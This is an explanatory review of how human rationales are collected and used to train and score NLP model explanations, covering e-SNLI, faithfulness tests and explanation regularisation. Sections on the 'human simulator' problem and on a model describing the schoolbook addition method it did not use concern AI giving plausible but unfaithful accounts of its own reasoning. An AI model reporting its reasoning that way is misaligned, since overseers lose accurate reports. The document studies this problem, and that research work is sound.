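# Supervising Model Explanations with Human Rationales: Cost, Scalability and the Transfer of Human Bias

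## What human rationales are and what they are used for

A human rationale is the reason a person gives for their answer to a particular input. Someone who labels a film review "negative" might mark the phrase that led them to choose that label, or write a sentence explaining why. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have collected rationales since the 2000s. They use them to train models and to compare with the explanations that models produce.

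### Explaining a single decision

A text classifier takes in a passage and outputs a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". If the classifier is a neural network, it computes the label through a very long chain of arithmetic, and a person can't tell from reading that arithmetic why a particular email was labelled spam. A high test score doesn't explain the label either. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that separated documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy using words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host".

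Explaining a single decision means answering "why did this input get this label?" for that input alone. A description of how the model behaves in general is usually called a global explanation. In the Christianity case, an explanation that pointed to "Posting" would have immediately revealed that the model was relying on an irrelevant word.

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of datasets for explainable NLP, starts from the idea that in any explanation someone explains something to someone. In a human rationale, an annotator, who may never have seen the model, explains the correct label. The rationale therefore explains why an answer is right, but a person using the model often wants to know why the model gave that answer. Much of the difficulty with human rationales comes from this difference.

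### The formats

A single example from e-SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, will illustrate all the formats. The task is to decide how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if it does neither.

The premise is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track." The hypothesis is "A white race dog runs around his yard." The label is contradiction. The first two rationales below come from the dataset, and the last two were invented for comparison.

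| Format | Rationale for "contradiction" |
|---|---|
| Highlight | "track" in the premise, "yard" in the hypothesis |
| Free-text explanation | A race track is not usually in someone's yard. |
| Structured explanation | Fact 1: a race track belongs to a sports ground. Fact 2: a yard belongs to a house. Fact 3: a dog cannot run in two places at once. |
| Reasoning trace | The premise puts the dog on a race track. The hypothesis puts it in a yard. Yards rarely contain race tracks, so these are different places. The answer is contradiction. |

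A **highlight** is a rationale made by marking the words, phrases or sentences in the input that support the answer. A highlight is sufficient if it supports the answer on its own, and comprehensive if the unmarked text does not support the answer. The highlight in the dog example is comprehensive because, without "track" and "yard", the remaining words give no reason to infer a contradiction. Wiegreffe and Marasović contrast this with a film review whose writer calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and declines to "waste any more words on it". Marking only the first phrase is sufficient, since it is clearly negative, but not comprehensive, because the rest of the sentence is also negative.

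The highlight in the dog example doesn't explain why "track" conflicts with "yard". The words conflict only once somebody adds a fact about where race tracks are. Tan (2022), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, classifies highlights as "evidence" and adds that "evidence alone does not explain". Marasović gives a more extreme example in *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability*, a lecture for students. A person looking at a photograph is about to tell its owner how cute the children in it are. The reason is that the person wants to be polite, but nothing in the input shows this, so there is nothing to highlight.

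A **free-text explanation** is a rationale written in ordinary sentences, and it may include facts from outside the input. The e-SNLI annotators highlighted words first and then wrote their explanations. Camburu and colleagues required them to reuse at least half of the highlighted words and to include some they had not highlighted, reasoning that a correct explanation has to connect the keywords. In the dog example, the phrase "is not usually in" connects them. The annotator wrote "usually" because some people do keep a track in the yard, so the reason rests on an ordinary expectation about yards, as everyday reasons tend to.

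**Structured explanations** are also in natural language, but dataset designers restrict their form. Some datasets require a chain of separate facts, others a fixed set of connecting phrases or inference rules. In WorldTree, a dataset of elementary-school science questions, an explanation has 6.3 facts on average, linked by the words they share. Wiegreffe and Marasović found no common definition for this group, and the term mostly covers anything between marking words and writing freely.

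A **reasoning trace** is a step-by-step text that leads from a question to an answer. The 2021 review had no category for it and listed the most similar datasets in two different tables. It classed a collection of about 101,000 algebra word problems with written-out solutions as free text, and StrategyQA, which has reasoning steps for 2,780 questions, as structured. A trace is distinguished less by its form than by coming before the answer. The annotator who wrote about the dog was justifying a label that was already given, whereas a model that generates a trace produces the steps first, and they become part of the input from which it computes the answer.

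### Three uses

Wiegreffe and Marasović name three purposes for collecting human rationales. The same sentence about the race track can serve all three, but it is used differently for each.

One use of rationales is as an extra training signal for the task itself. The label on the dog pair marks it as a contradiction but doesn't explain why, so a model can learn shortcuts. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a network shown only the hypothesis still predicts the right label 67% of the time in the dataset from which they built e-SNLI. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses, and certain words were associated with particular labels. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appeared mostly in contradictions. A rationale that marks "track" in the premise contains information that the label lacks. According to *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and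 Sonntag, 2022), the dominant way to use highlights for this purpose is explanation regularisation, which adds a penalty during training when the model's important inputs differ from those people marked. The aim is to make the model label more accurately, even if nobody reads its explanations.

Human rationales can also train a model to explain its own predictions by imitating explanations that people wrote. Camburu and colleagues built such a model in two ways. The first version predicted a label and then generated an explanation for it. Its label accuracy was 83.96%, practically the same as the 84.01% of a model with no explanations, but when the team graded a sample by hand, only about 35% of the explanations for correct labels were themselves correct. In the second version, one network wrote the explanation first, much as a reasoning trace comes before an answer, and another network predicted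 the label from that explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to about 82%, while the share of correct explanations rose to 50%, and to 64% with a stronger version of the network that wrote them.

The reversed order helps because a label computed only from the explanation must depend on it, but it is still unclear how the first network produces the explanation from the two sentences. A language model that writes a trace normally also has access to the original question, so its answer need not depend on the trace.

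The remaining use of human rationales is as a standard for scoring model explanations. Highlights are usually scored by how much they overlap with the annotator's. If a model marks "track" and "white" in the dog pair, it has found one of the annotator's two words and added one the annotator did not mark. Free text is much harder to score, because two good explanations may share hardly any wording. Camburu and colleagues tried BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. Comparing one human explanation with two others for the same pair gave a score of 22.51. The first of their models scored 22.40 against the same two, even though most of its explanations were wrong. They dropped the measure and graded the explanations by hand.

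### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and researchers often measure it by overlap with human rationales. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output.

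An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a classifier paired with a separate text generator that has learned from human explanations. Suppose such a system is given the race dog example, and its classifier has picked up the shortcut described above. The classifier outputs "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains the word "yard", regardless of the premise. The generator, trained on half a million e-SNLI explanations, outputs "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." This sentence is reasonable, supports the correct label and matches the human rationale word for word, but it is false as an account of this prediction because the race track played no part in it. A faithful explanation would be something like "the hypothesis contains 'yard'", which would be unconvincing but far more useful to a developer.

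When an explanation generator is added to a classifier, the generator reads both the premise and the hypothesis, so it can explain well even if the classifier relies on shortcuts. A result in *e-SNLI* does not rule this out, because it comes from a network that could not see the premise. Camburu and colleagues trained that network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone, and 6.83 of the first 100 were correct, counting partial marks. A matching network that predicted labels got 66 right, so shortcuts that work for labels evidently do not work for explanations when the premise is hidden.

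Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this setting. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. When human rationales are used to score explanations, even close agreement is therefore evidence only of plausibility.

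A common way to test faithfulness is erasure, which removes words from the input and runs the model again. If the classifier outputs "contradiction" just as confidently after "track" is deleted from the premise, an explanation that rests on "track" is doubtful. Here sufficiency and comprehensiveness are measured on the model, which may not need the words that a person needs. One weakness of erasure is that it treats each word's contribution as independent of the others, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. They doubt that any explanation is strictly faithful, since each one simplifies what it describes, and they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness. Testing faithfulness is still an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their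 results can vary across tasks and models.

Large language models have made the distinction more pressing because they produce fluent explanations so easily. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's preferences between its answers, may work against faithful explanations. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to believe because the people comparing answers can see only how an explanation reads. Asking a model for a rationale can also change its answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment with three models on attitudes to affordable housing, warns that even then the rationale can be coherent and fit the final answer.

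### From film reviews to reasoning traces

The collection of human rationales began on a small scale with a 2007 study in which annotators highlighted the words in film reviews that supported seeing or avoiding the film. Crowdsourcing then made much larger collections possible. For e-SNLI, 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote an average of 860 explanations each. In 2021, Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 65 datasets of textual explanations, most of them only a year or two old. Human annotation, by crowdworkers, students, experts or the researchers themselves, accounted for over 90% of the collection. As far as Wiegreffe and Marasović could establish, all but one of the datasets were in English.

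Developers now train language models on reasoning traces, which look more like the worked algebra solutions than the highlighted reviews. People wrote some of these traces, and other models wrote many more. Models can also learn to reason with far fewer human examples. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, developed much of its step-by-step reasoning through outcome rewards, which depend only on whether the final answer is correct.

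Hartmann and Sonntag report that the film-review annotators took twice as long to label and highlight as to label alone. They suspect that writing a sentence takes longer than highlighting, but they found no study that compared the two.

Rationales may also carry over the assumptions and biases of the people who gave them. An annotator's notion of a normal yard does no harm in the dog example. But Tan points to research on admissions decisions, where people can use legitimate information to justify a preference based on race. A model trained on those justifications would have examples of the legitimate reasons but none of the racial preference behind them.

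Models can write rationales in place of people. *LiTEx* (2025), a classification of the reasons people give in natural language inference, cites work in which model-written explanations helped to approximate the spread of human judgements more cheaply than manual annotation. Another alternative is to train with outcome rewards, which use no written reasons. If the aim is to learn why a model produced the label "contradiction", it may be better to experiment on the model than to ask a person to explain the label.

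## Deciding what a human rationale can be ground truth for

Ground truth is the answers that a developer treats as correct when training or scoring a model. For labels, these usually come from people: if annotators agree that a film review is negative, a model that outputs "negative" is right. Researchers have extended this practice to explanations, counting a model's highlight as right when it overlaps with an annotator's. In *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, Sen, Samory and colleagues grant that this extension is intuitive in many cases but give several reasons to doubt it.

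A human rationale is a claim about why the input deserves its label, while a faithful explanation is a claim about the computation that produced the model's output. The two match only if the model relied on the same things as the person, which is usually what the developer wants to find out. Scoring explanations by their agreement with human rationales assumes this, so a high score shows only that the explanations are plausible.

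Such a score can favour the wrong explanation. The race dog classifier relied only on "yard", but the annotator marked both "track" and "yard". An explanation that highlights both words matches the annotator perfectly, while the accurate one, which highlights only "yard", misses a word. A developer who compares explanation methods by overlap will choose the one that hides the classifier's reliance on "yard" alone.

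The mismatch is clearest when the model is wrong. If the model labels the dog pair "entailment", the annotator's rationale still explains why the label should be "contradiction", so it can't explain the model's prediction. Sen and colleagues observe that researchers who compute overlap tend to ignore wrong predictions, although these are often the ones a developer most wants explained.

Accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned to reason roughly as people do. Some accurate models have, but the classifier that relied on message headers was accurate without doing so.

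### The human-simulator problem

A model rewarded for matching human rationales may learn to predict what a person would write instead of reporting what it used to reach its answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general version of this problem with a story about a vault.

Christiano and his co-authors imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would keep the diamond safe, while others would let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a picture of a diamond. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. They ask how to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using what the predictor represents.

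The obvious method, training the reporter on easy cases where people are sure what happened, may not make it answer honestly in hard ones, because two quite different reporters would do perfectly on the easy cases. A "direct translator" reads the answer off the predictor's internal state and translates it into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answer whenever the person is right, so they have the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). When the tampering is good enough to fool a person, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

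Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the simulator. That uncertainty is enough for them to reject the method, because they want one that works even in the worst case. They add that if the people labelling the videos ever make a mistake, training will favour the simulator, because it copies the mistake.

Their reporter answers questions about a diamond rather than about its own reasons, but a toy film-review classifier can show how the problem carries over to explanations. The classifier gives "wonderful" a score of +2 and gives "terrible", "boring" and "Marlow" a score of −2 each. Marlow is an invented director whose films happened to get bad reviews in the training data. Every other word scores zero. The classifier adds up the scores and outputs "negative" if the total is below zero and "positive" otherwise.

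Suppose we train an explainer to name the one word that best explains each label, using an annotator's highlights as ground truth. The explainer could become a direct translator, which looks up the scores and names the word that counted most, or a human simulator, which ignores the scores and names the word a typical annotator would highlight.

| Review | Classifier's label | Annotator's highlight | Direct translator | Human simulator |
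|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wonderful cast. | positive | wonderful | wonderful | wonderful |
| Terrible dialogue throughout. | negative | terrible | terrible | terrible |
| A boring second hour. | negative | boring | boring | boring |
| Another Marlow film, and a tedious one. | negative | tedious | Marlow | tedious |

If the training data contain only the reviews about the cast, the dialogue and the second hour, both explainers score three out of three, and the developer cannot tell them apart from the data. They differ on the Marlow review. Deleting "tedious" from that review doesn't change the classifier's output, but deleting "Marlow" changes the label to positive, so "Marlow" is the correct explanation. Yet if the developer adds this review to the training data, the simulator scores four out of four and the translator only three.

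Explanations are harder to supervise than reports about the diamond, because human labels can push training towards the simulator even when they are correct. People labelling the vault videos do this only when they make a mistake. The annotator of the Marlow review made no mistake, since the film is tedious and the reviewer says so. Careful annotators will penalise the truthful explainer whenever the classifier relies on something they wouldn't, and collecting more of their highlights adds more of these penalties. A held-out test scored against human highlights has the same fault. To tell the explainers apart, a developer has to change the input and run the classifier again. The developer can also train explainers on the results.

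Penalising the simulator directly is difficult. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or respond to changes in the predictor's internal state. A simulator that ignored the internal state would earn less reward. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the answers that a person would find consistent with the video. In the film example, a review might contain three unflattering words. An explainer could use the classifier's internal numbers to choose randomly which of the three to name, so its answers would vary with the classifier's state without describing it.

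Something like the human simulator has been found in a real model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines part of the computation the language model Claude used to add 36 and 59. One path approximated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model learned to explain addition by simulating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do addition without such guidance.

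The explanation "I carried the 1" would match a human rationale perfectly. This is a single case from a model that was replaced long ago, and the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. It is still better evidence than the vault story, because the researchers could compare the explanation with at least part of the model's computation.

### How well people report their own reasons

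Psychologists have long doubted what this report has so far assumed, that a human rationale is a reliable account of human reasoning, if not of the model's. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers changed people's behaviour and then asked them about it. In one, people agreed to repeat a learning task while receiving painful electric shocks. Those given only a flimsy reason for repeating it learned better and reacted less to the shocks physiologically than those given a good one. The researchers proposed that people given a flimsy reason had justified their choice by deciding that the shocks weren't so bad. But when asked, these people did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful than the others did.

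Another experiment tested people's memory of their own opinions. Participants wrote an essay against their own view, believing that they had freely chosen to do so, and their opinions shifted towards the essay's position. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, participants reported their new opinion as the one they had held then, unaware that it had changed.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain their own behaviour may be judging which cause would be plausible, rather than observing the actual cause. If so, their reports are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. On this account, people reason about themselves much as the human simulator reasons about a model.

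Choice-blindness experiments support the same conclusion. The experimenter secretly changes the outcome of a person's choice and then asks for the reasons behind it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites this work as showing that people can give convincing reasons even for these manipulated choices. Their reasons can't be a record of how they chose, because they are defending something they didn't choose.

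*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to Nisbett and Wilson, disputes the sceptical reading. It argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and that people might observe the process well enough while remaining ignorant of its causes. This may well be a sound defence of introspection, but it does little to support rationales, because an annotator who highlights the words that led to a label is making a claim about causes.

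How much it matters whether a rationale gives the annotator's actual reason depends on what the rationale is for. "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" is a good reason for the label "contradiction" whether or not it led the annotator to choose that label. Someone who wants a justification can check it against the two sentences alone. But the rationale is only good data on how people decide if it describes what led the annotator to the label.

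Justifications also have weaknesses. Tan points out that people who can give the right label can't always explain it, just as most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key but few can say why. One pair in e-SNLI has the premise "Several bikers on a stone road, with spectators watching" and the hypothesis "The bikers are on a stone road." The annotator explained that the spectators implied a bike competition, which has nothing to do with why the hypothesis follows. Other annotators just repeated the hypothesis. People also explain wrong labels, so having a rationale doesn't mean the label is right. Even a good explanation leaves out most of the steps, because people do not start from axioms. A machine explanation that includes one of the missing steps may be better than the human one but score worse when compared against it.

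### Testing human highlights on models

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, ran human highlights through the tests that researchers normally apply to machine explanations. They measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness by deleting words and watching the model. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted from the full text. Then:

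sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p on the full text − p on the highlight alone)

comprehensiveness = max(0, p on the full text − p on the text without the highlight)

Suppose a model is 95% confident that a review is negative. It is 75% confident when given only the highlighted words and 60% confident when given only the other words. The highlight has a sufficiency of 0.80 and a comprehensiveness of 0.35. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a faithful highlight should score high on both.

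Carton and his co-authors tested four types of model on six datasets. The most accurate was RoBERTa, a neural language model that was then the industry standard. With RoBERTa, the human highlights had an average sufficiency of 0.77 in e-SNLI and 0.85 in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. Comprehensiveness was much lower, between 0.3 and 0.5 across the datasets. The model often kept much of its confidence even after the researchers removed everything the annotators had marked, although in four of the six datasets the highlights were supposed to contain all the relevant evidence.

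These scores depend on both the highlight and the model. In five of the six datasets, the same human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler and generally less accurate models. The scores could also keep changing noticeably during training after accuracy had settled. A low score doesn't show whether the highlight or the model is at fault. In one example, the annotator didn't highlight the title of the album that the claim was about, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" in the hypothesis. The annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying", which is all a person needs, but sufficiency was 0.002 because the model hadn't learned that these words conflict.

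A highlight can help a model get the answer right while scoring below 1 on sufficiency, so it can be good evidence about the answer and still describe the model poorly. On MultiRC, where the average sufficiency was 0.85, RoBERTa was more accurate when given only the highlighted sentences. On e-SNLI, a model trained on full texts was significantly less accurate when given only the highlights, but a model trained only on highlights was more accurate with them than the first model was with full texts. In four of the six datasets, highlights alone gave higher accuracy than the full text under at least one of these two training methods. Carton and colleagues consider this promising for training on rationales.

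For some labels there is nothing to highlight. In one of the six datasets, annotators marked personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors. On average they marked 35% of the words in comments labelled as attacks and less than 5% in the others. As Tan notes, "no personal attack" means by definition that the text lacks evidence of one. The annotator's reason is something like "I read the whole comment and found no attack", which has to be expressed in a sentence rather than a highlight. Using the empty highlight as ground truth would imply that a model should predict "no attack" without relying on any of the words.

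Empty highlights also distort the measurements. For the comment "makes sense . have a good one .", the empty highlight had a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0. The model had a strong bias towards "no attack" and predicted it even when given no text, so an empty highlight seemed to support the label almost perfectly. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the sufficiency of an empty input and rescaling the result. After the correction, the highlights for "no attack" were barely more informative than no highlight. Anyone who tests highlights this way should make the same correction, particularly when the model defaults to one label.

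### Asking the model for its reasons first

If human rationales can't show what a model used, researchers can ask the model for its own rationale, but the request can change its decision. The affordable-housing experiment in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* measured how often this happened. Three models answered survey questions in the role of invented respondents, and the researchers repeated each set of questions in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a short rationale, and a rationale followed by a choice. They compared the choices in each rationale format with those in the choice-only format, making 360 comparisons for each model and rationale format.

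| Model | Choices that differed, rationale first | Choices that differed, rationale afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 1.4% |

When asked for the rationale first, the models made a different choice in between one-fifth and just over one-third of cases. The column for rationales given afterwards roughly shows how much of this is ordinary variation between runs, since by then the model has already chosen. This variation could account for most of the difference for Phi-4, whose choices changed about equally in both directions. It accounts for almost none of the difference for Gemma, whose support for the housing projects fell by an average of 0.356 points on a four-point scale when the rationale came first.

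These are small models, and questions of opinion have no correct answer to keep a model's choice stable, so the figures may not carry over to larger models or to factual tasks. Even so, a company takes a risk if it has a model output only decisions and later reruns it with a request for reasons in order to document them, because some of those reasons will belong to decisions the model didn't make the first time. Recording the rationale and the decision in the same run avoids this mismatch, though it doesn't establish that the rationale produced the decision.

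### When a plausible reason is what the user needs

A child who asks why 36 plus 59 is 95 should hear about carrying the 1. Even a faithful description of the two parallel paths Claude uses to add the numbers would not help her, because she is asking about the sum and needs to learn the human method.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that researchers should also judge a language model's explanations by actionability, or how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. For example, a doctor could use a model to set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses, check those arguments against the patient's record, and then decide alone. People could also use several models to argue for different views, in which case variation between the explanations would be an advantage.

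The same paper argues that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and that actionability complements faithfulness without replacing it. This warning applies to users who rely on an explanation's claims about the model. The doctor doesn't seem to need a faithful explanation, because the doctor relies on claims about the patient, which the record can confirm. But suppose a lender's model refuses an application because of the applicant's postcode and gives low income as the reason. The applicant can check the income figure against her payslips and contest the refusal if it is wrong. If the figure is right, and she finds a better-paid job and applies again, the model may refuse her again, because her income wasn't the reason for the first refusal.

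Even where plausibility is the right aim, plausible explanations can make errors harder to notice. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found a model's explanations persuasive although its answer was wrong. Persuasiveness also depends on the reader, since technical vocabulary may convince a patient when a doctor would see that the reasoning is flawed. Overlap with human rationales also doesn't measure whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. The paper suggests this comparison, which is a suitable measure, but it is an opinion piece and tests none of its proposals.

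### A test for choosing the target

Before collecting rationales, it helps to ask whether the correct explanation would change if the model had reached the same answer in a different way.

If it would stay the same, the explanation is about the answer, and human rationales can serve as ground truth. The child's sum is a case of this, and so is the doctor's list of evidence. Some conditions still apply:

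- People must know why the answer is right. Tan separates tasks in which models imitate human judgement from tasks in which the labels come from elsewhere, such as how popular a message became or whether a treatment worked. For the latter, people may not recognise the pattern at all.
- The format must be able to hold the reason. For "no attack", collect a sentence or nothing.
- Where reasonable people differ, as they do about hate speech, collect several rationales and don't treat one of them as the standard. Sen and colleagues think overlap suits a spellchecker better than a classifier for sexism for this reason.

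If the correct explanation would be different, the explanation is about the model, and human rationales can't be its ground truth, however many the developer collects. This applies to the Marlow classifier and to the applicant who wants to know what to change. The evidence has to come from the model's behaviour, and it is worth checking that the chosen measure can detect a fake explanation. Wang, writing about language models that explain human decisions, recommends comparing an explanation with what a narrator would produce after learning only the outcome. To apply the same check to explanations of models, a developer can give a separate language model the input and the classifier's label, but no access to the classifier, and ask it to explain the label. If its explanations score as well as the ones under test, the score isn't measuring faithfulness.

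## Training a model on human rationales

The training method determines what kind of human rationales a developer needs to collect. Some methods work with a few hastily marked phrases, but others treat every unmarked word as irrelevant and so need nearly comprehensive highlights. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, divide the methods by whether they use a rationale as a target for the model to reproduce, an input to the model, or a prior that favours some models over others.

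### Targets, inputs and priors

When a rationale is a **target**, the model learns to output it along with the label. For the race dog pair, the right output is "contradiction" followed by the sentence about race tracks and yards. Camburu and colleagues' first e-SNLI model worked this way, and its labels were no more accurate than those of a model trained without explanations. Hase and Bansal cite four studies that used written explanations as targets, and none found an improvement on the task itself. They call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations with no effect on its labels.

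When a rationale is an **input**, the model reads it together with the text it has to label. But a new text comes without a rationale, and having an annotator write one each time would defeat the purpose of automating the task. Human explanations also tend to reveal the label. For example, anyone who reads that a race track is not usually in someone's yard can guess "contradiction" without seeing the premise. A model that reads such explanations during testing may score well only because a person has already done the labelling. Developers can avoid both problems by having a model write the explanation, as in the second e-SNLI system, or by retrieving explanations that people wrote for other examples.

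In statistics, a **prior** is a preference among possible models that a researcher adds to the evidence in the data. A developer can use highlights to form a prior that favors models that rely on the marked words over others that label the training reviews equally well. The developer has to specify how a highlight translates into this preference.

| Role of the rationale | What people must provide | What the trained model needs for a new text |
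|---|---|---|
| Target | A rationale for each training example, in the form the model should output | The text alone |
| Input | Explanations that are also useful for other examples, if the model retrieves them | The text and a retrieved or generated explanation |
| Prior | Highlights, and a rule for turning them into a preference among models | The text alone |

### The contrast constraint

The 2007 study that began the collection of human rationales used them as a prior. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. A total above zero means "positive" and a total below zero means "negative". Let x stand for the words in a review, w for the weights, w · x for the total, and y for the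 correct label, which is +1 or −1. Ordinary SVM training looks for small weights that satisfy

y(w · x) ≥ 1

for as many training reviews as possible, so that the total has the right sign with some margin to spare.

Highlights add another requirement. For each highlighted phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a contrast copy of the review, v, without that phrase. The copy contains less evidence for the label, so the classifier should be less confident about it, by at least some amount μ:

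y(w · x − w · v) ≥ μ

The left side equals y(w · (x − v)), and x − v contains only words from the deleted phrase. The constraint therefore requires the words in each highlighted phrase to move the total towards the correct label by at least μ.

For example, an annotator might highlight "boring" in the negative review "A boring second hour". If "boring" has a weight of −0.4, "second" has −0.1 and the other words have zero, the total is −0.5. Without "boring" it is −0.1, so deleting the word reduces the classifier's confidence by 0.4. If μ is 0.6, this reduction is too small to satisfy the constraint, and training will tend to move the weight of "boring" towards −0.6.

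Dividing both sides by μ gives the same form as the ordinary SVM requirement, with (x − v)/μ in place of the review. A developer can therefore add each highlighted phrase to the training data as if it were a short extra review and run standard SVM software. Training may violate either requirement, but each violation incurs a penalty. The developer tunes μ and the sizes of both penalties on held-out reviews.

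This constraint doesn't restrict the words outside the highlights, which can still have any weight. If an annotator misses a good phrase, the model only loses the benefit of that phrase. Annotators of the film reviews were accordingly told that they needn't mark everything, and that anyone rereading a paragraph to find more phrases was "probably doing too much work".

### Accuracy and annotation time on film reviews

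One of the researchers highlighted an average of 8.55 phrases in each of 1,800 reviews. The team trained classifiers on up to 1,600 of these reviews and tested the classifiers on 200 others.

| Training reviews | Accuracy, no highlights | Accuracy, half the reviews highlighted | Accuracy, all highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

With 1,600 reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. Highlighting half the reviews gave most of this gain. The researchers also simulated a lazy annotator by keeping a random share of the highlighted phrases in every review. This gave about the same results as keeping all the highlights in a share of the reviews. They suspect a real lazy annotator would do better by marking the most noticeable phrases first, but a random simulation could not test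 this.

Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary SVMs on altered reviews. Deleting the highlighted phrases lowered accuracy, and keeping only those phrases lowered it further. The classifier evidently learns a good deal from words the annotator didn't mark, so training it on the highlights alone would be a mistake.

To measure the cost, two of the researchers and two paid students labelled 50 reviews without highlighting and another 50 with it.

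| Annotator | Minutes per kilobyte, label only | Minutes per kilobyte, label and highlights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 0.252 | 0.399 | 1.6 |
| Student 2 | 0.112 | 0.505 | 4.5 |
| Researcher 1 | 0.150 | 0.288 | 1.9 |
| Researcher 2 | 0.422 | 1.01 | 2.4 |

For three of the four students, highlighting took roughly twice as long as labelling alone. The researchers say the increase is modest because anyone who labels a review has to find reasons anyway, so only the marking is extra. The exception, Student 2, labelled reviews in under half a minute each, so highlighting may have required much closer reading.

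If highlighting takes twice as long per review as labeling, highlighting 800 reviews takes about as long as labeling 1,600, and it gave slightly higher accuracy (89.3% against 88.5%). Student 2, however, could have highlighted only about 355 reviews in the time it took to label 1,600. Highlighting looks more worthwhile when reviews are scarce, since the best result in the table came from highlighting every available review.

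The annotators mostly agreed on what to mark, and between 75% and 91% of each person's phrases overlapped with a phrase that someone else had marked. But overlap doesn't always mean agreement about the reason. One researcher marked part of "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as support for a positive label, and the other marked part of the same sentence as support for a negative one. The contrast constraint needs the label as well as the highlight, because the highlight alone doesn't show which label the words support.

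### Explanation regularisation

A neural network has no single weight for each word, so explanation regularisation needs another way to measure importance. It uses an attribution method, which is a procedure for calculating how much each input word contributed to the output. Many developers use attention weights, the numbers that control how much each word contributes when the network combines information from different words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the training loss as

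total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The task loss measures errors in the model's predicted labels. The explanation loss measures the mismatch between the model's importance scores and the human highlight, and λ sets the weight of the explanation loss.

Suppose a negative review says "Marlow directs tedious films". The annotator highlights only "tedious", but the classifier has learned to rely on the director's name.

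| | Marlow | directs | tedious | films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human importance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Machine importance | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Absolute difference | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The explanation loss is the mean absolute error, (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.4. If the task loss is 0.3 and λ is 1, the total loss is 0.7. Moving 0.3 of the importance from "Marlow" to "tedious" would cut the explanation loss to 0.25. Training can therefore reduce the total loss this way even if the model already predicts the correct label. If the annotator had highlighted two words, each would have a target of 0.5, so that the human scores still add up to 1.

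The zeros in the top row make this method more demanding than the contrast constraint. Every unmarked word has a target of zero, so the loss penalizes the model for using a relevant word that the annotator missed. Highlights from an annotator who was told to skim are therefore a poor fit. A developer using this loss should ask annotators to mark every word that supports the label, or choose a less strict version that only requires marked words to score higher than unmarked ones.

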